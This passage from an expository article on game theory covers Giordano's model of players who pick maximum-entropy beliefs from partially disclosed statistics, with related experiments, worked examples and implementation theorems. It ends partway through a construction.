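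Grünwald and Dawid generalise the result to other ways of scoring forecasts. Every proper score has its own entropy, the expected penalty of a forecaster who knows the true distribution. Under regularity conditions, maximising that entropy over a convex plausible set gives the best worst-case forecast for that score. Each loss in Giordano's class is the negative of such an entropy. Squared distance is too, up to a constant, because it corresponds to the Brier score, which penalises forecasters by their squared error. The forecasting argument therefore supports minimising some convex loss, but it doesn't determine which one or require the loss to be steep.

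This way of choosing a belief also protects the players against the wrong risk. Giordano's players are cautious in an imaginary forecasting contest and then use the resulting belief in the actual game, whereas worst-case players are cautious about their payoffs. The two firms are not paid for forecasts, and believing that the letters are independent does not protect them from a consultant who always sends opposite letters.

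Grünwald and Dawid neither advocate nor criticise maximum entropy. They caution that worst-case reasoning has problems of its own, and that using other entropies doesn't remove the conflict with Bayesian updating that Teddy Seidenfeld and other critics point out.

### Splitting a message in two

The main objection to these rules is that the selected belief depends on how finely one describes the possibilities. Suppose the consultant publishes nothing and each firm can hear A or B. Each of the four profiles then has probability 1/4, so firm 1 thinks firm 2 is equally likely to hear either letter. If firm 1 expects firm 2 to obey, it is indifferent between the two standards.

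Now suppose the consultant can recommend B to firm 2 either by letter or by phone. The two messages mean the same thing, but there are six profiles, each with probability 1/6. Firm 1 therefore assigns probability 2/3 to firm 2 being told B, and it strictly prefers B whatever it is told itself, even though the standards and payoffs are unchanged. Under every loss in Giordano's class, splitting a message into equivalent ones can change the chosen belief in this way, and a designer who chooses the messages can exploit this.

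Splitting a message into several versions can change only the parts of a player's belief that the published moments do not determine. If the consultant also discloses that firm 2 hears A half the time, firm 1's belief stays at 1/2 however many versions of B there are.

Philosophers know this problem from the principle of insufficient reason, and Seidenfeld argued in the 1980s that maximum entropy has it too. In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, Halpern and Koller give the example of an object we know nothing about. If "colourful" is the only property in the language, maximum entropy gives it probability 1/2. If the language instead has the properties red, blue and green, and "colourful" means having at least one of them, seven of the eight combinations are colourful and the probability is 7/8.

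In another of their examples, someone learns that half of all birds fly. With the properties "bird" and "flies", there are four combinations, and maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/2 that something is a bird. With the properties "bird" and "flying bird", there are only three, because a flying bird must be a bird. Two of the three are birds, so the probability rises to 2/3.

Halpern and Koller then prove that no other rule does much better. Suppose a rule always gives the same answer in equivalent languages, and gives "colourful" a probability α strictly between 0 and 1 when one knows nothing about it. One also knows nothing about red, blue or green, so the rule must give each of them α too. If a colourful object is exactly one of red, blue or green, the probability of "colourful" is then 3α, which contradicts the original α. More generally, when such a rule starts only from facts about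 what can and cannot happen, it yields essentially nothing beyond what follows by logic. It also cannot treat unrelated properties as independent by default. These results rule out both standard cases, the uniform belief and the product belief. A player who wants to avoid representation dependence altogether is left with little more than the plausible set.

Defenders of maximum entropy can reply that the choice of language carries information, since someone who lists red, blue and green separately presumably has a reason. Halpern and Koller have some sympathy for this view, but they also imagine two agents who have different vocabularies because their sensors differ, and who have not yet observed anything. It would be odd for these agents to disagree about the distance to a tree, and odder for them to swap opinions when they swap sensors. The reply is even weaker when a designer with an interest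 in the outcome writes the list of messages. For example, Firm 1 has no reason to think that the consultant added a phone line because B is more likely.

Halpern and Koller propose requiring the same answer only across a limited class of reasonable translations. For example, one may replace "colourful" with "red, blue or green", but not "red" with "sparrow". For the two firms, this class could include splitting B into a letter and a phone call, but a rule that gives the same answer after such a split could not treat all message profiles symmetrically.

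*Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through* (Grünwald, 2013) offers such a remedy by giving each outcome a weight and measuring entropy relative to the weights. If the letter and the phone call each carry half the weight that B had before, firm 1 goes back to a belief of 1/2. With fixed weights, every equivalent description leads to the same answer. Sometimes the weights are obvious, as with the six faces of a die. When they aren't, people can disagree about the weights instead of the language.

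For those cases, Grünwald suggests using maximum entropy to answer only certain questions. If the quantity of interest is a linear combination of the published functions, every plausible distribution gives the same answer. If it is some other function of their values, spreading the weight evenly over those values gives an answer that does not depend on the description, though it may be wrong. In all other cases, he considers any specific answer basically arbitrary and advises against using maximum entropy.

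By this standard, the product belief is better justified than the uniform one. When the consultant publishes how often each firm hears A, the two disclosed functions indicate whether firm 1 heard A and whether firm 2 did. Their values together identify the profile, so the firms' belief in independence does not depend on the description. When the mediator in Chicken publishes only that one cell never occurs, the disclosed function equals zero on all three remaining cells. It does not distinguish them, so the belief that they are equally likely is arbitrary. Giordano can accept this conclusion because he treats the rule as a heuristic. His results require only that people form beliefs this way, whether or not they should.

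## Experiments on how people fill in missing statistics

Whether Giordano's results apply to real audiences depends on what people do when a published description leaves out a statistic. If the missing statistic is a correlation, someone who settles on one belief treats a particular value, such as zero, as fact, while someone who plans for the worst case avoids bets that would turn out badly under an unfavourable correlation. Experiments have found both behaviours, though mostly in different tasks.

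### Neglecting a known correlation

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid subjects to estimate unknown numbers, described as the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each drew an independent, unbiased estimate. Every subject saw A's estimate and three reports from intermediaries. In the uncorrelated condition, the intermediaries passed on the estimates of B, C and D. In the correlated condition, each intermediary reported the average of A's estimate and one of the other three.

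Enke and Zimmermann (2013), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example in which the true number was 10 and the computers drew 12, 9, 10 and 0. The best estimate is the average of the four draws, 7.75. Subjects in the correlated condition saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could still work out the original draws. For example, 10.5 is the average of 12 and B's draw, so B drew 9. Someone who just averages the four reports gets 9.88, because this gives A's draw 5/8 of the weight instead of 1/4.

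The experimenters scored each answer on a scale from 0, for the best estimate, to 1, for the plain average of the correlated reports. In this example the median answer was 8 in the uncorrelated condition and 9.2 in the correlated one, and 9.2 gives a score of (9.2 − 7.75)/(9.88 − 7.75) = 0.68. Over all ten rounds, the typical subject also scored 0.68 with correlated reports, against 0.05 with uncorrelated ones. Each condition had 47 subjects. Another 94 subjects played for triple the stakes, and their scores were almost the same, at 0.65 and 0.02.

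Scores varied widely between people. Enke and Zimmermann fitted a statistical model that sorts the 94 subjects who saw correlated reports into types. With two types, about 17% of subjects corrected for the correlation almost completely, and the other 83% had an average score of 0.79 with a lot of noise. With three types, a small erratic group separates from the second type, which leaves 69% of all subjects in that type, with an average score of 0.83.

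Most subjects could do the arithmetic once they noticed the problem. The median score fell to 0.09 when the experimenters added a hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries do. It fell to zero when the instructions advised subjects to work out the average of the computers' estimates, and also in a simpler version of the task. But not everyone improved, and the mean score fell from 0.62 to about 0.25 with the hint and 0.33 with the advice.

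In another treatment, the intermediaries multiplied the estimates of B, C and D by 1.5, and nearly everyone undid the multiplication, so subjects did not take every number at face value. Experience helped less than one might expect. When 144 people traded an asset whose value was the unknown number, they learned the true value after every round, but their median score was still 0.69, and market prices erred in the direction that neglect would produce.

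Giordano cites this experiment as evidence of correlation neglect, but it does not test his belief rule. The instructions explained exactly how the correlation arose, so the plausible set contained only the true process, and his rule would have given that process under every loss in his class. The experiment supports the product belief indirectly, because people who treat reports as independent after reading that they are not will probably do the same when nobody mentions the correlation. It provides no evidence about worst-case planning, since subjects earned money for accurate estimates and had no risky option to avoid.

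*Correlation Neglect in Portfolio Choice* (Eyster and Weizsäcker, 2016) found a similar mistake in investment decisions. Subjects faced pairs of problems in which the assets had different correlations but the attainable returns were identical. Someone who maximises expected utility would pick the same returns in both problems, but the subjects chose very differently. Some of their choices fit a belief that the assets were uncorrelated, and others fit a habit of putting half the money in each asset. The equal split isn't evidence that people select a belief or plan for the worst case, because it doesn't require any view about the correlation.

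In *How to Alleviate Correlation Neglect*, Weber, Laudenbach and Ungeheuer found that investors ignored the correlation between returns when they read a description of the joint probabilities, but accounted for it when they sampled returns from the same distribution. A designer who wants the audience to assume independence should therefore publish summary numbers and keep the raw data private.

### Avoiding an unknown correlation

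In *Ambiguous Correlation*, Epstein and Halevy (2017) left the correlation between two urns unknown. They showed students the urns, each holding two balls, and said only that every ball was red or black. One ball would be drawn from each urn. The students chose between betting on the colour of the ball from one urn and betting on whether the two drawn balls would match.

A subject might rather bet on red than on a match, and rather bet on black than on a mismatch. If this subject had a single belief, red would have to be more likely than a match, and black more likely than a mismatch. These cannot both be true, because the probabilities of red and black sum to 1, and so do those of a match and a mismatch. The opposite pair of preferences is inconsistent with a single belief for the same reason.

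Preferring the single urn makes sense for someone wary of the unknown relationship between the two urns. The urns might have the same majority colour or different ones, and this affects only bets that involve both.

Doubt about the contents of each urn isn't enough to explain this preference. Suppose a subject is sure that both urns contain the same share p of red balls and that the draws are otherwise independent. The probability of a match is then p² + (1 − p)², which is at least 1/2 for any p. A subject who dislikes not knowing p should find a bet on a match attractive.

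In the main design, Epstein and Halevy identified strict preferences by raising the prize for one of the two bets from $25 to $26. A subject who still chose the $25 bet must have strictly preferred it. In a second design, other subjects chose between each bet and various sums of money, which showed roughly what each bet was worth to them. The table leaves out the few subjects who gave contradictory answers.

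| Choices fit | Paired bets (129 subjects) | Bets against money (74 subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| All four bets equally good | 47% | 31% |
| One belief, in which the colours are related | 26% | 11% |
| No single belief, single urn preferred | 19% | 34% |
| No single belief, two urns preferred | 8% | 24% |

Depending on the design, between 27% and 58% of subjects made choices that fit no single belief. Caution about the correlation explains only the choices of those who preferred the single urn, between 19% and 34% of the total. The subjects with the opposite preference may have worried more about the contents of one urn than about how the two urns were related, and some may have answered inconsistently.

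Only the first row fits Giordano's rule. If the experimenter discloses no moments, every loss in Giordano's class gives each of the four colour pairs a probability of 1/4, so all four bets are equally good. But the first row probably overstates how many people think this way, because a $1 difference may have been too large to reveal a weak preference. Subjects in the second row behaved as if they had a single belief, but not the symmetric one that Giordano's rule selects.

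The experiment supports caution, but not worst-case planning over the whole plausible set. When nothing is disclosed, that set contains every distribution, and the worst case for each of the four bets is a certain loss, so a worst-case player would also be indifferent. Subjects who strictly preferred the single urn must have ruled out some distributions themselves. For example, they may have felt sure that each colour had at least a 30% chance, but thought that the chance of a match or a mismatch could be as low as 20%.

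Telling players that each urn yields red half the time would have distinguished the two rules. A bet on red would then win with probability 1/2, but the probability of a match could be anything from 0 to 1. A worst-case player would strictly prefer the bet on red, while a player who assumed independence would be indifferent, like the firms that know how often they each hear A.

### Feedback pooled over several games

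*Feedback spillover and analogy-based expectations*, by Huck, Jehiel and Rutter (2011), describes an experiment in which subjects repeatedly played several games against each other. In some treatments they saw only how often their opponents had chosen each action across all the games combined. In others they also received the breakdown by game, and how easy it was to use varied by treatment.

Suppose opponents choose Left 90% of the time in one game and 30% in another, and the two games are equally common. The pooled frequency of Left is then 60%. A player who sees only this number and expects Left 60% of the time in each game is neglecting the correlation between the game and the action. Huck and colleagues found that play under pooled feedback eventually settled into the pattern this mistake predicts, with players responding to the pooled frequencies as if they applied to every game. As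 with Enke and Zimmermann's hint, it was not enough for the information to be available. When subjects also had the breakdown by game, their play was sometimes closer to this pattern and sometimes closer to Nash equilibrium, depending on how accessible the breakdown was.

This result supports selecting one belief, but not Shannon entropy in particular. If the games are equally common and players know this, the label-swapping argument applies to the games, so every symmetric, strictly convex loss predicts 60% in each.

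### Choosing between conflicting models

More recent evidence favours worst-case planning. In *Choice with Competing Models*, Ambuehl and Thysen (2025) asked subjects to choose between two investments, each recommended by an adviser with a different account of how four variables affected one another. One or both accounts could be wrong, and subjects could check them against charts of the correlations in data from the true process.

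About three fifths of subjects consistently rejected accounts that contradicted the data. Another fifth noticed contradictions in simple correlations between two variables but missed those that appeared only after holding a third variable fixed. The rest made no consistent use of the data. Most subjects could therefore discard accounts that did not fit the published statistics, which is the first step for both Giordano's players and worst-case players.

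Ambuehl and Thysen ran a treatment to find out how people choose when they cannot discard either account. Subjects saw only what each adviser predicted for both investments, without the data or the details of the accounts. For example, the first investment might pay $60 if its own adviser is right and $40 if the other adviser is right, while the second might pay $80 or $10, depending on which adviser is right. A cautious subject takes the first because its worst outcome is better, while someone who focuses on the best outcome takes the second.

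Two thirds of subjects chose cautiously, and a third chose based on the best case. The share choosing based on the best case fell to about a tenth when the experimenters presented the payoffs as in a standard gambling experiment, so much of the apparent optimism probably came from confusion about what the advisers' predictions meant.

This experiment is better evidence for worst-case planning than the urn experiment, because subjects compared the possible payoffs directly. But they had to follow one of two advisers, whereas a plausible set usually contains infinitely many distributions. They also had no intermediate investment available, so they could not act on a compromise between two extreme beliefs, which Giordano's players can choose.

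### Maximum entropy and the choice of moments

None of these experiments tests maximum entropy itself, and none includes a designer who chooses which moments to disclose. Knapp and Stelzeneder (2026) do vary the disclosure of a single statistic. Their participants receive messages from senders who may be dishonest, and only some treatments reveal the share of dishonest senders. But the experimenters decide when to reveal it, so no player can use the disclosure strategically.

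A test of maximum entropy would need uneven frequencies, because all the losses in Giordano's class give the same belief when each firm hears A half the time. An experimenter could use the case in which each firm hears A 90% of the time, and ask subjects who hear B how likely the other firm is to have heard B. An answer near 10% would favour Shannon entropy over the Tsallis rule, which gives 26%.

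For Giordano's designer, it matters more whether people's beliefs shift when one message is split into two equivalent ones. The experimenter could test this by publishing nothing about the frequencies and adding a phone call as a second way to recommend B. If subjects then became no more confident that the other firm had been told B, the designer could not influence them by splitting messages, even if they did settle on a single belief.

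## Outcomes reachable with action recommendations alone

A designer who can send the same recommendation by letter or by phone can influence players' beliefs through the number of available messages. If the designer instead has exactly one message for each action, every message is a recommendation. The game's actions then determine the list of messages, and the designer chooses only the true process and which moments to disclose. Giordano calls an outcome directly implementable if a designer can bring it about with these recommendations when players follow them.

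Because the players obey their recommendations, the distribution of recommendations is also the distribution of play. To implement an outcome μ, the designer must therefore draw recommendations from μ while leading the players to a belief under which they want to obey. The outcomes the designer can implement depend on how far the players' belief can differ from the process that actually generates the recommendations.

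### Which beliefs a designer can induce

The consultant in the earlier example always sends the two firms opposite letters. When the consultant publishes only that each firm hears A half the time, the firms believe that their letters match half the time. If the consultant instead wants them to believe that the letters match 80% of the time, with 40% on each matching pair and 10% on each mismatched pair, no choice of moments will work. Any moment that has the same value under this belief and under the true process also has that value under every mixture of the two. The mixture with weight 5/8 on the belief and 3/8 on the truth makes all four pairs equally likely. This mixture is plausible whenever the 80% belief is, and it has a lower loss under every rule in Giordano's class, so the firms would never settle on the 80% belief.

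The same argument applies to any true process η and any belief q. Whatever the designer discloses, if q is plausible, so is every distribution on the line through q and η. Players keep the belief q only if no other distribution on that line has a lower loss. Giordano proves that this condition is also sufficient, provided q gives positive probability to every profile that can occur under η.

To state the condition with derivatives, let f(m) be the rate at which the loss L changes at q as the probability of profile m increases, for each m that has positive probability under q. The designer can induce q from η if and only if q covers the support of η and

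Σ f(m) · [q(m) − η(m)] = 0.

The sum is, up to sign, the slope of the loss at q along the line to η. It must be zero if players select q. Steepness ensures that q gives positive probability to everything that occurs under η, so one can move a short way from q along the line in either direction without making any probability negative. Both directions lead to plausible distributions. If the slope were not zero, the loss would fall in one direction and players would not have selected q.

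For the converse, suppose that the slope is zero. The designer announces which profiles have probability zero under q, which is true because η never produces them either, and publishes the average of f. Since the slope is zero, f has the same average under q as under η, so q is plausible. Now take any other plausible distribution r. A strictly convex function lies above its tangents, so

L(r) > L(q) + Σ f(m) · [r(m) − q(m)].

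The sum is zero because r also has the published average. Every rival to q therefore has a higher loss, and players select q.

The designer can reach any belief achievable by disclosing moments with at most two moments, one for the support and one for f. If q gives every profile positive probability, the average of f is enough.

### Making a process look more random

Giordano also writes the condition in terms of the Bregman divergence, which measures how far a convex function at one point lies above its tangent at another:

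D(η, q) = L(η) − L(q) − Σ f(m) · [η(m) − q(m)].

When the slope is zero, the last term disappears and D(η, q) = L(η) − L(q). The divergence is positive unless η and q are equal, so the true process has a higher loss than a false belief about it. Under Shannon entropy, a designer can make a process look more random than it is but never less. If the true process already makes all profiles equally likely, no disclosure can mislead the players.

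Grünwald and Dawid explain the divergence as the extra penalty a forecaster should expect for announcing q when the true distribution is η.

For Shannon entropy, f(m) = log q(m) + 1. The ones cancel because both distributions sum to 1, which leaves

E_η[log q] = E_q[log q],

where the subscript indicates which distribution the average uses. Since −log q(m) measures how surprising m is to someone who believes q, the players' average surprise must be exactly what they expected. The condition is equivalent to KL(η, q) = H(q) − H(η), where KL(η, q) = Σ η(m) log [η(m)/q(m)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the Bregman divergence that belongs to Shannon entropy. For the firms that always receive opposite letters, the true process has an entropy of 1 bit and their belief has 2 bits. The divergence between them is 1 bit, as required.

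One direction of this result follows from Grünwald and Dawid's earlier work, in which a forecaster who announces the distribution with the highest entropy expects the same logarithmic penalty under every plausible distribution. The true process is plausible, so the equality must hold for any belief that maximises entropy. Giordano adds the converse, that a designer can induce any belief that satisfies the equality and covers the true process.

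The equality can fail if the loss is not steep. Grünwald and Dawid give an example with a number that can be −1, 0 or 1 and has a published average of −0.8. Minimising squared distance to the uniform distribution selects 80% on −1, 20% on 0 and nothing on 1. Suppose the number is in fact −1 in 90% of cases and 1 in 10%. Moving the belief further from the truth would lower the loss but require a negative probability on 1. The belief therefore sits at the edge of the plausible set, where the slope need not be zero. Under the matching Brier score, a forecaster who announces this belief expects a penalty of 0.32 but incurs 0.24 on average.

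### From beliefs to outcomes

When a player hears the recommendation aᵢ and expects the others to obey theirs, obeying is optimal if the obedience inequalities hold for that recommendation, with the selected belief q in place of the true distribution. All players therefore want to obey exactly when q is a correlated equilibrium. Combining this with the condition on beliefs gives Giordano's characterisation of direct implementation:

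An outcome μ is directly implementable if and only if some correlated equilibrium q gives positive probability to every action profile that has positive probability under μ, and q has the lowest loss of all distributions on the line through q and μ.

Every correlated equilibrium passes this test, since the designer can set μ = q and publish the full distribution. Each correlated equilibrium q that is not uniform on its support also contributes the outcomes μ that satisfy one linear equation, which restricts the direction from q to μ. The directly implementable set is the union of the sets contributed by all correlated equilibria. If the game has only one correlated equilibrium, a single equation describes the whole set, which is then convex.

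Suppose the profiles are grouped by their probability under q. If μ gives each group the same total probability as q does, the condition holds for every loss in Giordano's class. This is because a symmetric loss has the same derivative with respect to any two profiles in the same group, so the true process can move weight between them without affecting the slope. The designer can publish the total for each group, and players will spread it evenly within the group.

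Giordano gives an example in which each player chooses h, m or l. The game is symmetric, so the table lists only a player's own payoff for each pair of choices.

| | Other plays h | Other plays m | Other plays l |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Playing h** | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| **Playing m** | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| **Playing l** | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The designer always gives both players the same recommendation: m half the time, h a quarter of the time and l a quarter of the time. If the players knew this, a player who heard h would switch to l and earn 10 instead of 9. But there is a correlated equilibrium q that puts 1/2 on (m, m), 1/12 on each of (h, h), (h, m) and (m, h), and 1/20 on each of the other five profiles. Both q and the true process give these three groups of profiles total probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

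A player who hears h and believes q thinks the other player heard h, m or l with odds of 5:5:3. Playing h or l then yields 68/13, while playing m yields 60/13, so the player is willing to obey. A player who hears m or l does strictly better by obeying. Both players therefore obey and earn 6.75 on average, although they expected about 5.43.

### Chicken with one true statement

In Giordano's version of Chicken, two firms each decide whether to stay small or expand in a market with room for one expansion. Suppose the payoffs are as follows.

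| | Small | Expand |
|---|---|---|
| **Small** | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| **Expand** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the firms know the distribution of recommendations, a firm that hears "small" obeys only if its rival is at least as likely to have heard "expand" as "small". In a symmetric correlated equilibrium, both firms can therefore stay small at most a third of the time. The best equilibrium assigns probability 1/3 to each outcome except (Expand, Expand) and gives each firm (5 + 2 + 7)/3 = 14/3, or about 4.67.

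An industry analyst instead tells both firms to stay small every time, and publishes only that the two firms never both hear "expand". The firms then consider the other three pairs of recommendations equally likely, so their selected belief is the best correlated equilibrium. A firm that hears "small" thinks its rival is equally likely to stay small or expand. Staying small yields an expected (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5 and expanding yields (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, so obeying is optimal. Both firms therefore stay small and earn 5 each. A firm that knew the true process would expand and earn 7.

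This works for every loss in the class because the selected belief is uniform on its support. The analyst could use the same published statement to implement any other outcome on those three cells, including one in which the first firm always expands and the second never does.

With these payoffs the firms are only just willing to obey, but the example doesn't depend on that. In Aumann's version of Chicken, where two cautious players earn 6 each, players strictly prefer to obey if they consider the same three cells equally likely. The same statement then gives each player 6, compared with 5.25 in the best symmetric correlated equilibrium.

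With Aumann's payoffs, this construction also needs the statement. If the mediator published nothing, players would consider all four cells equally likely, and one who heard the aggressive recommendation would expect 3.5 from obeying and 4 from being cautious. In the game with 5s, by contrast, the uniform belief over all four cells is a mixed Nash equilibrium. The analyst could therefore publish nothing and still have both firms obey, even if it always told both to expand and they earned nothing.

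### Coordination with published frequencies

In another of Giordano's examples, two divisions of a company each choose a technical standard, A or B. Both want to choose the same one, but division 1 (the row player) prefers A and division 2 prefers B.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

In the mixed Nash equilibrium, division 1 chooses A with probability 2/3 and division 2 chooses A with probability 1/3. The resulting distribution puts 2/9 on (A, A), 4/9 on (A, B), 1/9 on (B, A) and 2/9 on (B, B).

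The designer publishes that division 1 is told to choose A two thirds of the time and division 2 is told to choose A one third of the time. If the divisions adopt the belief that maximizes Shannon entropy given these frequencies, they treat their recommendations as independent. Their belief is then exactly the mixed equilibrium, so they obey. The designer actually sends (A, B) two thirds of the time and (B, A) one third of the time. This matches the published frequencies, but the divisions never choose the same standard, so each gets a payoff of 0 instead of the 2/3 it expects on average.

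A designer could do much less harm if the divisions knew its process. The obedience inequalities would then limit the probability of (A, B) to at most twice that of either matching cell, and the probability of (B, A) to at most half that of either. Mismatches could therefore make up at most 5/9 of cases, their share in the mixed equilibrium. The same published frequencies are also consistent with a helpful process. If the designer matched the recommendations as often as the frequencies permit, the divisions would coordinate two thirds of the time and earn 1 each.

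The example depends on Shannon entropy. Let t be the probability that both divisions hear A. The published frequencies imply that both hear B with probability t too, and that (A, B) has probability 2/3 − t. When division 1 hears A, it compares 2t from obeying with 2/3 − t from switching, so it obeys if t is at least 2/9. The other three recommendations lead to the same threshold. Shannon entropy gives t = 2/9, exactly the threshold. Tsallis entropy of order 1/2 gives about 21.2%, which is below the threshold of about 22.2%, so neither division would follow its recommendation if it expected the other to obey.

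### A zero-sum game under two losses

Giordano works out the Shannon condition for a variant of matching pennies. The row player wins whatever the column player loses.

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |
| **a₂** | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |

The only correlated equilibrium is the mixed Nash equilibrium, in which each player chooses their first action with probability 1/3. The action pairs (a₁, b₁), (a₁, b₂), (a₂, b₁) and (a₂, b₂) then have probabilities q = (1/9, 2/9, 2/9, 4/9). The row player earns 2/3 on average, which is the value of the game.

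With a single candidate for q, the Shannon condition becomes one equation. Let k be the number of players who hear their first action. Each such player halves the probability of the profile, so q = (4/9) · (1/2)^k and log q = log(4/9) − k log 2. The average of log q is the same under μ and q exactly when the average of k is. Under q this average is 2/3, so μ is directly implementable if and only if

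2μ₁₁ + μ₁₂ + μ₂₁ = 2/3.

The designer can implement every such outcome by publishing one number, the average of k. Publishing how often each player is recommended their first action would lead to the same belief if both frequencies were 1/3, but it would restrict the true process more. For example, the average of k allows the outcome (0, 2/3, 0, 1/3), in which the column player never chooses b₁.

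The outcomes that satisfy the equation form a triangle with corners (1/3, 0, 0, 2/3), (0, 2/3, 0, 1/3) and (0, 0, 2/3, 1/3). Within it, the row player's average payoff is 1/3 + 3μ₁₁, which ranges from 1/3 to 4/3, so the designer can halve or double the value of the game to the row player.

The lower end of that range is reachable even though the row player can guarantee 2/3 by ignoring the recommendations and playing a₁ with probability 1/3. Under the selected belief, obeying also yields 2/3, so the row player has no reason to prefer the safe strategy. The designer still needs an indifferent player to obey. No disclosure in this game can make obedience strictly better, because the only belief that supports it leaves both players indifferent.

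Consider the outcome (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3), in which the players never choose (a₁, b₁). It satisfies the Shannon condition, since 0 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. Under Tsallis entropy of order α, with α between 0 and 1, the derivative of the loss is proportional to −q(m)^(α−1). Let w = 2^(α−1), which lies between 1/2 and 1. After dividing out a common factor, the condition is

μ₁₁ + w(μ₁₂ + μ₂₁) + w²μ₂₂ = (1 + 2w)²/9.

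For this outcome, the left-hand side is (2w + w²)/3. The right-hand side is larger by (1 − w)²/9, which is positive for every w below 1, so the outcome is unreachable under every Tsallis entropy of order below 1. At order 1/2, a designer who wants to avoid (a₁, b₁) has to put about 71.3% probability on the two cells with zero payoffs, instead of 66.7%.

The following table compares several outcomes.

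| Outcome (μ₁₁, μ₁₂, μ₂₁, μ₂₂) | Row player's average | Shannon | Tsallis, α below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/9, 2/9, 2/9, 4/9) | 2/3 | Reachable | Reachable |
| (1/9, 4/9, 0, 4/9) | 2/3 | Reachable | Reachable |
| (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/3 | Reachable | Not reachable |
| (1/3, 0, 0, 2/3) | 4/3 | Reachable | Not reachable |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | Not reachable | Not reachable |

The Shannon and Tsallis conditions are different linear equations in μ₁₁ and μ₁₂ + μ₂₁, and their only common solution is μ₁₁ = 1/9 and μ₁₂ + μ₂₁ = 4/9. A designer who doesn't know which of these losses the players use can therefore shift weight only between (a₁, b₂) and (a₂, b₁). Payoffs are zero in both cells, so average payoffs stay at their equilibrium values.

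### Why the revelation principle fails

When players know the true process, a designer can implement any outcome with action recommendations alone that it could implement with other messages. In the zero-sum game, however, the designer can make the players always choose (a₁, b₁) only by using more messages than the recommendations.

The standard proof of the revelation principle merges all messages that lead to the same action. Suppose the players' belief q over a larger set of messages implies a distribution p over action profiles. By the usual averaging argument, p is still a correlated equilibrium, so players who kept the belief p after the merger would follow the recommendations.

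However, players do not keep p once the designer merges the messages. They select a new belief from the distributions over action profiles that fit the disclosed moments. They can arrive at p only if it has the lowest loss on the line from p to the true outcome, and merging the messages does not ensure this. Some of the original moments may also no longer exist, because they concerned differences between messages that are now the same.

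The consultant who could recommend B to firm 2 by letter or by phone faces the same problem. If the consultant publishes nothing, merging the two messages lowers firm 1's belief that firm 2 was told B from 2/3 to 1/2. With a single message for B, the consultant could keep that belief at 2/3 by publishing 2/3 as the frequency of B, but only if it were true. A second message for B raises the belief without any claim about the actual frequency.

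The revelation principle can still hold when knowledge of the process is incomplete. *Ambiguous Persuasion with Prior Ambiguity* (2025) proves it for a single decision maker who faces a set of possible signals. The proof merges messages separately within each signal, which leaves everyone's expected payoff under that signal unchanged. The decision maker therefore faces the same problem as before, and obeying the recommendation remains optimal. Giordano's players also start from a set of distributions, but they narrow it down to one belief, and the result depends on whether they do so before or after messages are merged.

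In *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication*, Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues (2024) prove that recommendations are also enough for a decision maker who dislikes such uncertainty, as long as they carry out the plan that seemed best before the message arrived. An averse decision maker may want to randomise as a hedge, but the designer can build the randomisation into the recommendations. Cheng and colleagues attribute most earlier failures of the principle to dynamic inconsistency, in which people abandon their original plan after hearing a message. Giordano's players are dynamically consistent because they settle on q in advance and update it by Bayes' rule. The principle fails for them because q depends on the list of messages.

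## Outcomes reachable with any messages

In the zero-sum game, a designer limited to action recommendations cannot make the players choose (a₁, b₁) every time. Giordano shows that three messages per player are enough. The row player plays a₁ after message m₁ and a₂ after m₂ or m₃. The column player plays b₁ after m₁′ and b₂ after m₂′ or m₃′. The designer publishes nothing, so the players believe all nine message profiles are equally likely.

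Whatever message arrives, each player thinks the other will choose their first action with probability 1/3. These are the mixed equilibrium probabilities, so neither player can gain by responding differently. The designer in fact always sends (m₁, m₁′), so the row player wins 2 every time, although both players expected an average of 2/3.

The same device works for any mixed equilibrium whose probabilities are rational numbers. The designer gives each action a number of messages proportional to its equilibrium probability and publishes nothing. For example, the game with actions h, m and l has a mixed equilibrium with probabilities 1/5, 7/15 and 1/3. If each player has three messages for h, seven for m and five for l, both players expect to earn 4 and are willing to follow any message they receive. If the designer always sends messages for h, each player earns 9.

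### Giordano's main theorem

An action profile is coherent if it has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. An outcome is jointly coherent if it gives positive probability only to coherent profiles. Giordano proves that every implementable outcome is jointly coherent and that, when all payoffs are rational numbers, every jointly coherent outcome is implementable.

With irrational payoffs, the designer can still produce any jointly coherent outcome exactly, but the players' responses may be only approximately optimal. For any ε > 0, there are messages, a true process and a disclosure that produce the outcome and under which no player can gain more than ε on average by changing their response to any message.

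The condition restricts which profiles can occur but not how often. The players can play a profile every time even if its probability is one in a million in one correlated equilibrium and zero in all the others.

### Why incoherent profiles are out of reach

Suppose a designer implements an outcome μ with some true process η, and let q be the selected belief over message profiles. Each player's response to each message is optimal given q. Let p be the distribution over action profiles that would result if q generated the messages. In that case the players' belief would be correct, so p is a correlated equilibrium by the averaging argument behind the revelation principle.

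The loss is steep, so q gives positive probability to every message profile that can occur under η. Any action profile that the players choose with positive probability under η is therefore also chosen with positive probability under q. That action profile has positive probability in p, so the action profile is coherent.

Steepness is essential here. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and each earns 1 unless both choose B, when each earns 0. The profile (B, B) is incoherent, because a player told B would switch to A if there were any chance that the other had also been told B. The designer publishes only that each player hears A 90% of the time, but always sends both players the same letter. Players who minimise squared distance to the uniform distribution, which isn't steep, believe that they never both hear B. A player who hears B therefore expects to earn 1 from either choice and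 obeys, so 10% of the time both choose B and earn 0.

Under every loss in Giordano's class, a player who hears B assigns some probability to the other having heard it too, and so chooses A. Messages therefore cannot lead both players to choose B, but one player can choose B in equilibrium as long as the other is certain to choose A.

### Building a belief out of copies

For the other direction, the designer starts from a correlated equilibrium p that gives positive probability to every profile in the desired outcome μ. Suppose the probabilities in p are fractions with a common denominator k, so that p(a) = kₐ/k for each action profile a. Giordano's construction then has five steps.

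1. Give each player k copies of every recommendation. Each action profile a now corresponds to a block of message profiles, which is a k × k square when there are two players.
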